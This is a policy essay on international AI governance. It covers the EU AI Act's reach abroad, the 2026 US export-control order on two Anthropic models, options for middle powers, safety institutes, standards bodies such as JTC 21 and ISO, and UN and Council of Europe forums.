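*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argued in February that EU practices would spread if companies found it cheaper to follow them than to prepare separate paperwork for every country. By April, Christoph doubted that they would spread, because a developer can change its paperwork for each market without changing the model. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, EU data protection law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that collect and store personal data, and running a second, weaker system for other markets would have saved them nothing. Iradukunda, by contrast, expects the EU's Code of Practice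 to spread because its safety measures change the model itself.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than this suggests. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, the models Iradukunda was writing about, because the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. But he thinks the EU can influence those changes only if it specifies them early enough. His doubts about timing, at least, look justified, since the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) still found many of the issues that matter most to providers unclear in September 2026, a month after enforcement began.

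How far one state's rule protects people elsewhere also depends on how the developer complies. After the Grok scandal, xAI blocked sexualised deepfakes only in places where they are illegal, so hardly any of the protection reached people elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic had to keep two models away from foreign nationals, couldn't do so at short notice, and switched them off for everybody. Software can sort users by location much more easily than by nationality, and refusals trained into a model are even harder to vary by country. The EU largely lets developers choose their own safeguards, so they also decide how much protection people outside the EU get.

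Legislatures have copied the Act less than some expected. When it was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of it. The think tank CEPA later found that Peru had passed laws resembling the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concluded that the Act's influence abroad fits the Brussels effect less well than "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions try their own versions of a rule and learn from one another.

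South Korea, like the EU, uses computing power to identify the most capable models, but its threshold is ten times higher and a model must also meet two other conditions. Korea's law therefore follows the European approach but covers no additional models.

### The US export-control order of June 2026

The United States has more direct power over most frontier models, because their developers are on its territory. It used that power on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another company had told officials that it could bypass the safeguards on a related model, Mythos 5. The administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the company a letter.

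Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement, and Anthropic disabled both models for all users |
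| 26 June | The department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

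With a single letter, the US government removed two American models from every country at once, which no other government could have done. It didn't need a new law or anyone else's consent. Users in Berlin and Nairobi lost access along with those in Chicago, and the German and Kenyan governments had no say in when it was restored.

The legal basis was shaky. The department relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given the models' reported ability to attack computer systems. But it found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner regardless of country. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it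 had concluded in three advisory opinions, which it still publishes, that remote use of software isn't one. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

The order also made American policy harder to predict. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that officials had acted at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, on a third party's claim and without notice or published criteria. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote when the controls ended that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That statement gives other developers little idea of what they would have to change.

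They have still had to take the threat seriously. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter, describes early government access to models as voluntary. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and cites OpenAI's restricted launch as evidence. OpenAI complied without an order, though it may have had other reasons to cooperate.

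Both critics' objections leave room for a government to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power with compulsory disclosure and court review. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical characteristics that would make a model subject to controls. Either change would give developers some warning while still letting officials act quickly.

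The diplomatic harm is harder to measure. The administration has a programme to promote exports of American AI, and Ball told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind that programme was "no longer relevant" to US decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) considers the order in the context of other countries' growing wish for AI of their own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed meeting where participants said that many members of Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, wanted reassurance about access to American models, and that several firms were turning to Chinese ones. These remarks are anonymous and include no figures, so they show that allies were worried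 but not how many changed supplier.

If users switch to Chinese models, the order has less effect on safety. CEPA notes that many Chinese systems have fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and that American export controls don't apply to them. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that, in the same month, researchers found that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu matched the latest American ones at finding flaws in software. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, which it had been testing.

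### European enforcement against developers abroad

The European Commission can demand information about a model, run its own tests, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model within the EU. It can't switch off an American model worldwide. A developer based abroad must appoint a representative in the EU for the Commission to deal with. Beyond that, the Commission's influence depends mainly on the developer wanting to keep selling to 450 million people. A company that left the EU market would escape most of its duties, and Europeans would lose the model.

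European enforcement is predictable for companies. Developers could read the AI Act two years before the Commission could fine any of them. The tradeoff is that enforcement is slow, since a procedure with requests for information and a right to reply isn't designed to take a model offline at short notice.

Regulating AI can also strain the EU's relations with Washington. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* reports that Lutnick linked relief from American tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules, and argues that such pressure contributed to the delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The evidence is circumstantial, based on public statements and the order of events. The technical standards weren't ready, and the EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models even though those rules affect American frontier developers most directly.

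In the two-state example, the large market gained only 1 unit by acting alone, so a tariff that cost it more than that would make the rule a net loss, even if every developer complied worldwide. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so nobody yet knows whether it would impose a large fine on an American developer during a trade dispute.

### What middle powers can do

Most governments have neither the American kind of power nor the European kind. Schwab and colleagues use "middle power" for a place that has no frontier developer but matters as a market or a maker of rules. The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks the AI safety community has misjudged what such countries can achieve. He argues that European technology rules used to spread because they attracted little political attention, but AI now attracts more. He also argues that no treaty will bind the US government, because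 it treats control over its developers as a strategic interest. In his view, middle powers that try to constrain frontier development will achieve little and may harm themselves, since they already bear the disruption that AI causes while earning few of the profits. He concludes that they should govern how people and organisations use AI in their own countries.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most middle powers already test AI. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. A legislature can change such a body's mandate on its own, without waiting for a treaty on which AI abilities to prohibit.

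The two positions are compatible. Suppose Kenya's parliament let a regulator suspend a product when a government test showed that it helped people make biological weapons. That rule would govern deployment, as Leicht recommends, and wouldn't need Washington's approval. But it wouldn't stop someone in another country from using the same model to make a pathogen that later reached Kenya. The developer could also refuse to provide the model for testing, or leave the Kenyan market at little cost. Schwab and colleagues' proposal is therefore strongest against harms that arise where people use the product, such as unfair lending, and much weaker against a pandemic.

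Middle powers have some other options, which the same study describes:

- **Completing an existing law.** Dubai's international financial centre restricted some commercial uses of autonomous systems in 2023, and in 2026 it added the certification scheme that those restrictions needed in order to work.
- **Buying carefully.** Japan's 2026 procurement guideline tells suppliers of generative AI what evidence they must provide. Leicht accepts conditions like these if they treat foreign and domestic models alike, but warns that favouring local suppliers leads to protectionism. A developer would find it harder to ignore several large economies that asked for the same evidence.
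- **Using financial supervisors.** They already have powers over banks and a working system for reporting incidents. They have none over companies outside their sector, and a model failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not trigger any report.
- **Borrowing European powers.** Iradukunda proposes that countries record serious incidents under the same categories as the EU's Code of Practice and pass them to the AI Office, which can investigate the developer.

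For the biological test, borrowing is the most promising of these options, because the AI Office can require changes to the model itself, which might reach Kenya too. It also has the most obvious weakness, since the AI Office is short of staff for its own cases and, Iradukunda warns, the richer partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda.

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile want stronger powers of their own. Each has drafted a bill that would make providers evaluate their models, assess large-scale risks and report incidents, but none of the bills has passed.

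### Safety institutes and their network

Governments need test results before they can attach consequences to them, and safety institutes are the main public source. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU pledged to create such institutes and link them in a network, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, with the UK coordinating in 2026. The list doesn't include China, which builds many of the world's most capable models.

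Germany is also planning an institute, though its scope is unsettled, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. The government's decision refers mainly to cybersecurity, but a state secretary has since indicated a broader scope. If the institute focuses on cybersecurity, it might never test AI models for biological risks.

The members have very unequal resources. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while in 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one. Their joint work has focused on methods. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. Such exercises help institutes get comparable results, but they don't determine whether a model may go on sale.

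Access to unreleased models usually depends on the developer's agreement. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The following month, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury and the security agencies the lead on early access and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new arrangement would connect to CAISI's testing. The US could therefore have two government channels for examining the same model, with no requirement to share findings between them.

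In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) compared public information on 24 countries and found a similar imbalance. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public information may miss confidential testing, but a confidential arrangement wouldn't help a foreign regulator much.

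Institutes without enforcement powers may learn more, because a developer may be more willing to show an unfinished model to a scientific body than to an agency that can fine it. But the developer can stop cooperating just when the findings become embarrassing. A government could keep the institute separate from the regulator but require it to report any result above a stated danger level to the regulator, and require the regulator to respond by a deadline. Some developers might share less, knowing about the reporting duty. A legal right of access, like the EU's, would reduce that problem for models sold in the country.

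The network could also make each test more useful abroad. Christoph proposes a standard summary that gives the model's version, how much access the testers had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, which statistical methods they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether a British test met Japanese requirements without repeating it. Institutes could keep their different methods, and governments wouldn't have to agree on how safe a model must be. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so avoiding repeated tests would free some of them to examine untested models. Kenyan officials could also read a British finding that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, though they would still need a Kenyan law that let somebody act on it.

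## What standards bodies can supply

Standards bodies write agreements of the kind that would let one country rely on another's test of an AI model. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. The count is weak evidence of safety, because a standard may describe a process to follow, a test to run or a result to achieve. Regulators need a required result, or pass mark, to know when to keep a product off the market.

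### How a standard is made

An ISO project starts with a proposal, and member countries vote on whether to take it up. Experts in a working group write drafts, and the committee comments on them until nobody maintains a serious objection. National standards bodies then vote on a near-final text, and ISO publishes it. ISO develops AI standards jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists projects at each of these stages in February 2026. Countries were voting on whether to begin a standard on teams of humans and machines, had approved, with comments, a committee draft on certification schemes, and were holding the final ballot on guidance for human oversight.

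The EU's AI standards come from two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts work for companies, consultancies, universities, public agencies and civil society groups, but only national bodies such as Germany's DIN can vote. These bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment on a draft, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A draft passes only if enough national bodies support it and those bodies represent enough of the population.

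Four European organisations representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental interests have special rights to join any working group as experts, attend committees as observers and submit opinions that every voter sees during the ballot (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

### Four ways a voluntary standard gains force

A legislature can reward companies for following a standard, as the EU does, or only require them to explain how they use one. California's SB 53 takes the second approach, requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks but letting them choose which ones. Faveri and colleagues see an advantage in several countries building the same standard into their rules, because companies then have less reason to look for the laxest country.

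A government can refuse to buy hiring software from a vendor that doesn't meet a standard. It can often do this without passing a new law, but the refusal puts no pressure on a vendor that doesn't want government business.

**Contracts and insurance.** A bank can make certification a condition of its contract with a vendor, and an insurer can charge more for an uncertified product or refuse to cover it. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the standards body BSI, promises buyers of one AI standard more confidence from customers and investors and less exposure to liability, though BSI has an interest in selling copies. A job applicant rejected by the bank's software isn't a party to the bank's contract with the vendor and usually can't enforce it.

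The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. A country that follows the standard is harder to challenge for obstructing trade. The agreement therefore gives ISO's committees some influence over the laws of countries that had no part in writing the standard. It covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a factory robot than to a model that customers use over the internet, which may count as a service.

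### The EU's presumption of conformity

The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, shows how the European system works.

1. The Act sets a general requirement. Article 17 tells makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning organised procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products.
2. The Commission asks for standards that supply the detail. It sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and revised it in 2025.
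3. JTC 21 writes a draft and the national bodies vote. The vote on EN 18286 closed in January 2026 and failed on both the number of countries and their population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version on 12 July.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests.
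5. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as it did for EN 18286 on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.
6. A company that follows the standard then counts as complying with Article 17 until an authority shows otherwise.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A vendor of hiring software could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still break the Act's rules on data quality.

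The European Commission can't rewrite a standard's technical content. In a reply to an official inquiry in February 2026, it said its powers were to refuse to cite a standard and, if necessary, to write its own "common specifications", though it had no plans to write any at that stage. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

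### Late standards, and none for general-purpose models

Three years and five months passed between the Commission's first request and the citation of EN 18286. The other standards are taking even longer. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets a target of the end of 2026. The two organisations gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed a draft that passed its public enquiry to skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

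The table shows the latest known step for each of the main standards.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 and 2 | Logging, transparency and human oversight; accuracy and robustness | Going to the Commission for review before enquiry in early 2026 |
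| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | Under revision in February 2026, to reach the Commission by 15 June |

The dates for risk management come from DIN (2026) and those for cybersecurity from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The last two rows rely on the trade unions' newsletter, so those drafts may have progressed since it was published.

The Commission cited EN 18286 about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, it would cite the risk management standard in late July 2027, about four months before the postponed high-risk duties for hiring software begin. That would leave vendors little time to adapt, and a failed vote could use up those four months.

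The number of published standards overstates progress on standards for the AI Act. In July, ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. At most one of the 18 was written to support the AI Act, since CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called EN 18286 the first such standard.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed in mid-2026, and the citation of EN 18286 in October didn't change that, because EN 18286 concerns high-risk systems. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only the requirements for those systems, so finishing every draft in the table would still leave general-purpose models without one. Until somebody writes such a standard, the developer of a frontier model has only the code of practice, which doesn't give it a presumption of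 conformity.

### Processes, tests and pass marks

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard that requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, so a bank could be certified without having examined the model it rents.

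The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, also describes a process. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A supplement from July 2024 applies it to generative AI and lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the risks. NIST suggests ways to measure risks but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

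The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has worked on benchmarks, which are common sets of tasks with a scoring method. Tanner and colleagues report that a workshop at a July 2026 summit built on the benchmarking work of the ITU's Study Group 21. At the same summit, a Chinese research academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation resources from around the world. A benchmark can show that one model answers more questions about pathogens than another, but someone still has to decide what score is too high.

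| | Process | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | No | No |
| NIST framework | Yes | Suggestions only | No |
| JTC 21: quality management (EN 18286) | Yes | No | No |
| JTC 21: risk management (prEN 18228) | Yes | Methods for judging whether safeguards are enough | No, the provider sets its own |
| ITU benchmarking | No | Yes | No |

JTC 21 comes closer to setting tests in its draft on datasets, which defines ways to measure whether data are complete, correct and representative. Its draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to DIN's summary of the draft's scope, "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

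The committee has good reason to leave the level open, because how much danger the public should accept is a political question that engineers have no mandate to answer. But if the legislature also leaves it open, the company decides. For the biological test, standards bodies could supply the measuring method (which tasks, how many volunteers, how to report uncertainty), and a legislature or regulator could set the limit. Standards bodies could start on the method before any country had agreed on a limit.

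### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Suppose a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wants to sell its model in Kenya, and an official there asks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. For the certificate, an outside auditor looked at the developer's policies, interviewed staff and sampled records. The auditor may have seen that the company lists biological misuse as a risk, has a named manager responsible for it, and recorded a test before the last release.

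The certificate is somewhat useful, because the official knows from it that the company has a working procedure, whom to ask about it and which records ought to exist. It doesn't show what the test was, how the model scored or whether the test was hard enough to expose the danger.

A certificate also doesn't reveal how much risk the developer allows. Suppose volunteers complete 20 percent of a set of laboratory tasks without the model and 30 percent with it, a rise of 10 percentage points. One company's policy is to stop a release if the rise exceeds 5 points, while another stops one only if it exceeds 50 points. Only the second company would release this model, but both could be certified because each has a documented limit and keeps to it.

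The certificate may not cover the relevant work, since the developer chooses which activities to include and could leave out research. The model may also have changed since the audit. The Kenyan official would learn more from the certificate's scope, the developer's risk limit and the test report for the version on sale, but no Kenyan law requires the developer to hand them over.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's. Trade rules accept this kind of reason for departing from an international standard. BSI says that a company already certified to the standard can still map its existing system to the Act's duties.

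### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, citing a spring 2025 survey by the committee.

The survey doesn't settle how many participants come from industry. It drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and the trade unions' newsletter cautions that the responses may not be representative. More than half of the respondents, or at least 74 people, came from outside industry, but if all 49 who didn't reply worked for industry, the non-industry share could be as low as 38 percent (74 ÷ 195). An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants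 to name those clients. Outsiders can't check experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

The Commission also defends industry's role because companies have much of the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that the Commission applies to its own expert groups, no company that makes AI systems could take part. This is a sound argument against excluding companies, but JTC 21 could include them and still publish which participants work for them.

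The staff time and money needed to take part are a more basic obstacle. One large company can assign several engineers to a project for years, while a charity may have one person covering all the standards it follows. In February and March 2026 alone, experts on EN 18286 had to work through more than a thousand comments and attend a five-day meeting in London or online. Even a copy of the draft risk management standard costs at least €173.40 from DIN.

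The EU pays part of the cost. On average, it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation for their work on all standards, not just those for AI. The money has bought some influence. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the small-business organisation chairs the one that wrote EN 18286. The Commission's account suggests that ECOS only monitors the AI work, which is a weakness because environmental harm is already among the risks that AI rules cover least.

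Poorer countries have less say in setting standards. JTC 21's voters are European, although its standards will affect anyone who sells high-risk AI to Europe. ISO gives each participating country one vote, but voting on a finished draft gives a country less influence than having an expert help write it. At the ITU, governments are full members, so Kenya has the same formal standing as Germany. These rules don't show how much influence countries have in practice. Measuring how often a poorer country changes a text would require attendance records and the authorship of accepted comments.

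### When a technical choice affects rights

Committees that write AI standards have to decide what is fair, which committees that write standards for ladders or plugs seldom do. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes these decisions as "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights.

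The draft standard on bias illustrates the problem. Imagine that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 50 of the men and 25 of the women hold. Hiring software selects exactly those 75 people. It has made no errors about either group, so a measure based on errors shows no bias. A measure based on selection rates shows a large difference, because the software selected 50 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women. Mathematics can't determine which measure the standard should use, and the choice affects which applicants can expect protection.

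The Commission answers that elected lawmakers set the requirements and that it reviews every standard before giving it legal effect. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. In January 2025 it also told the campaigners that far more rights groups take part in this work than in other product safety work (European Commission (2025)).

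The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely accepted this. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration and called the Commission's review of standards meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness, but her suggestions don't bind CEN and CENELEC.

People can at least read finished harmonised standards, because in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them (Euronews, 2024). The Commission maintains that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court took no position on those documents. A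 women's rights group can comment on the bias standard during the public enquiry, but it can't find out which experts argued for which measure or who employs them.

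## The record of treaties, the UN and other international forums

Standards bodies can work out how to measure a danger, but governments have to decide how much of it to accept. Governments need a forum to agree on limits that apply in more than one country, and several exist. To judge what a forum can do about a gap, it helps to know which countries belong to it, what it may decide, whether its decisions are binding, who checks compliance and what it has delivered.

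### The gaps the UN counted in 2024

In 2023 Secretary-General Guterres convened a group of experts, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to advise on international AI governance. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes three kinds of gap. A representation gap exists when countries that AI affects have no part in the talks about governing it, a coordination gap when separate initiatives don't fit together, and an implementation gap when commitments by governments or companies don't lead to results.

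To measure representation, the advisory body checked which of the UN's 193 members were party to each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a statement by G7 ministers and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven |
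|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Only G7 members could be party to the G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have endorsed every initiative, and all seven did. The count of 118 countries that endorsed none is more informative, because endorsing a single initiative was enough to leave that group. But non-members can join the OECD's principles, so some of the 118 may have stayed out because they saw no reason to join. The count also leaves out the UN's own instruments, in which poorer countries do take part.

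A country could close its representation gap by attending every meeting and still have no law on AI, so the count shows which countries help to write international rules but not whether people in those countries are covered by them.

Coordination is also weak inside the UN. The advisory body listed 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI and marked 23 of them as binding. The true number is at least 25, since the list leaves the Chemical Weapons Convention and a World Trade Organization agreement unmarked. The body found another 29 documents written specifically about AI, none of them binding. No UN agency covers AI as a whole. Each deals with its own subject and the matching ministry in each country, so UNESCO works with education ministries and the ITU with telecommunications ministries.

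The Biological Weapons Convention is one of the binding instruments, and both Germany and Kenya belong to it. It obliges members to prevent anyone from developing biological weapons on their territory, and a government could read that as a reason to require the biological test. But the convention doesn't mention AI, and no international body verifies that members comply.

The advisory body did not propose an inspectorate to close the implementation gap. Some of the organisations it consulted wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth". It reported feedback that states would have to accept treaty obligations before anyone could monitor or enforce them, and that nobody had yet made the case for monitoring or enforcement. The report came out in September 2024, before the break-ins and the training pause of 2026.

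### What the General Assembly set up

The advisory body made seven recommendations. The UN General Assembly acted on two of them in August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution created the scientific panel, whose first findings appeared in July 2026, and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are more modest than what the advisory body proposed.

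| | Proposed in 2024 | Adopted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's output | Annual report, quarterly digests, and extra reports on new risks or governance gaps | Annual summary report, with thematic briefs if the panel wants them |
| Policy dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Sharing serious AI incidents | Voluntary, at the dialogue | Not among the listed topics |
| Money | A separate global fund for AI skills and infrastructure, with the need put at $350 million to $1 billion a year | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

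Leaving out incidents soon caused a problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two weeks after the first Dialogue closed, and the UN had no agreed way to pass the warning on. An annual meeting would itself have been a slow way to share warnings, but governments could have used it to set up a faster one.

The panel may describe risks and evidence, but its reports must be "non-prescriptive" under the resolution, so it can't recommend that states require testing. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may regulate or enforce anything, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The resolution also limits both to non-military AI.

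The resolution addresses the panel's independence by requiring members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their service. It doesn't require anyone to publish those disclosures, so the panel can comply without outsiders being able to check. The resolution also calls for donors' contributions to be made public, which arguably includes the amounts that the panel has left out.

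The United States let the resolution pass. But six months later it strongly objected to the panel's creation and asked for a recorded vote on the 40 members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

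More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, so many of the 118 countries in the advisory body's bottom group must have been there. That narrows the representation gap, although attending a two-day meeting gives a state less influence than helping to draft an agreement. The meeting's formal product is a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. States don't vote on the summary, and it doesn't bind them.

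The second Dialogue, planned for May 2027 in New York, will be harder because its co-chairs must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Assembly will draw on these when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue, during the session that opens in September 2027. It may also decide then whether the two bodies should continue, though the Dialogue will have met only twice.

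### Where governments agree and divide

The July statements give some idea of what those common understandings might contain. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compared what delegations said. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The analysis concludes that a human rights approach divides governments.

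This is probably right about some of them, but leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of rejecting them. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose purpose is to protect human rights, so its omission can hardly mean that it rejects the idea. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 but raised human rights when it spoke for itself. A bloc's statement leaves out whatever any influential member dislikes, so it may not reflect what most members think.

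Civil society groups from poorer countries also take different positions from the Group of 77, so the bloc does not fully represent the views of those societies. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* and the Global South Alliance called for an approach led by the Global South and based on human rights.

Delegations agreed on wider access to AI technology and to the skills needed to set conditions on its use. EJIL: Talk! considers this the theme most likely to produce real commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development. There was less basis for commitments on safety. Many speakers wanted some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace or security.

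An agreement on access would help with part of the biological problem. If it paid for evaluators in Nairobi, Kenya could check a developer's test results, which most countries can't do now. But the agreement wouldn't require the developer to produce any results, and wider access to an untested model could increase the danger.

By the General Assembly's annual debate in September, a few leaders wanted further international action on AI. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that Türkiye's President Erdoğan called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged states to negotiate a UN convention on AI. South Korea's President Lee proposed a global hub to keep any country from being excluded from AI's basic benefits. Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping". This is a practical worry,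 because whoever administers a rule that keeps dangerous models off the market can also decide who gets the safe ones.

### The Council of Europe convention

Türkiye belongs to the Council of Europe, which wrote the only binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), but it has not signed the treaty. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It requires each state that joins to pass or keep laws that protect privacy and equality, make someone accountable for harm, and provide for oversight suited to the risk. States must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium.

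The convention's articles on remedies would matter to a job applicant rejected by software. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. This duty applies only as far as the state's other international obligations already require a remedy, so the convention adds detail to existing rights more than it creates new ones.

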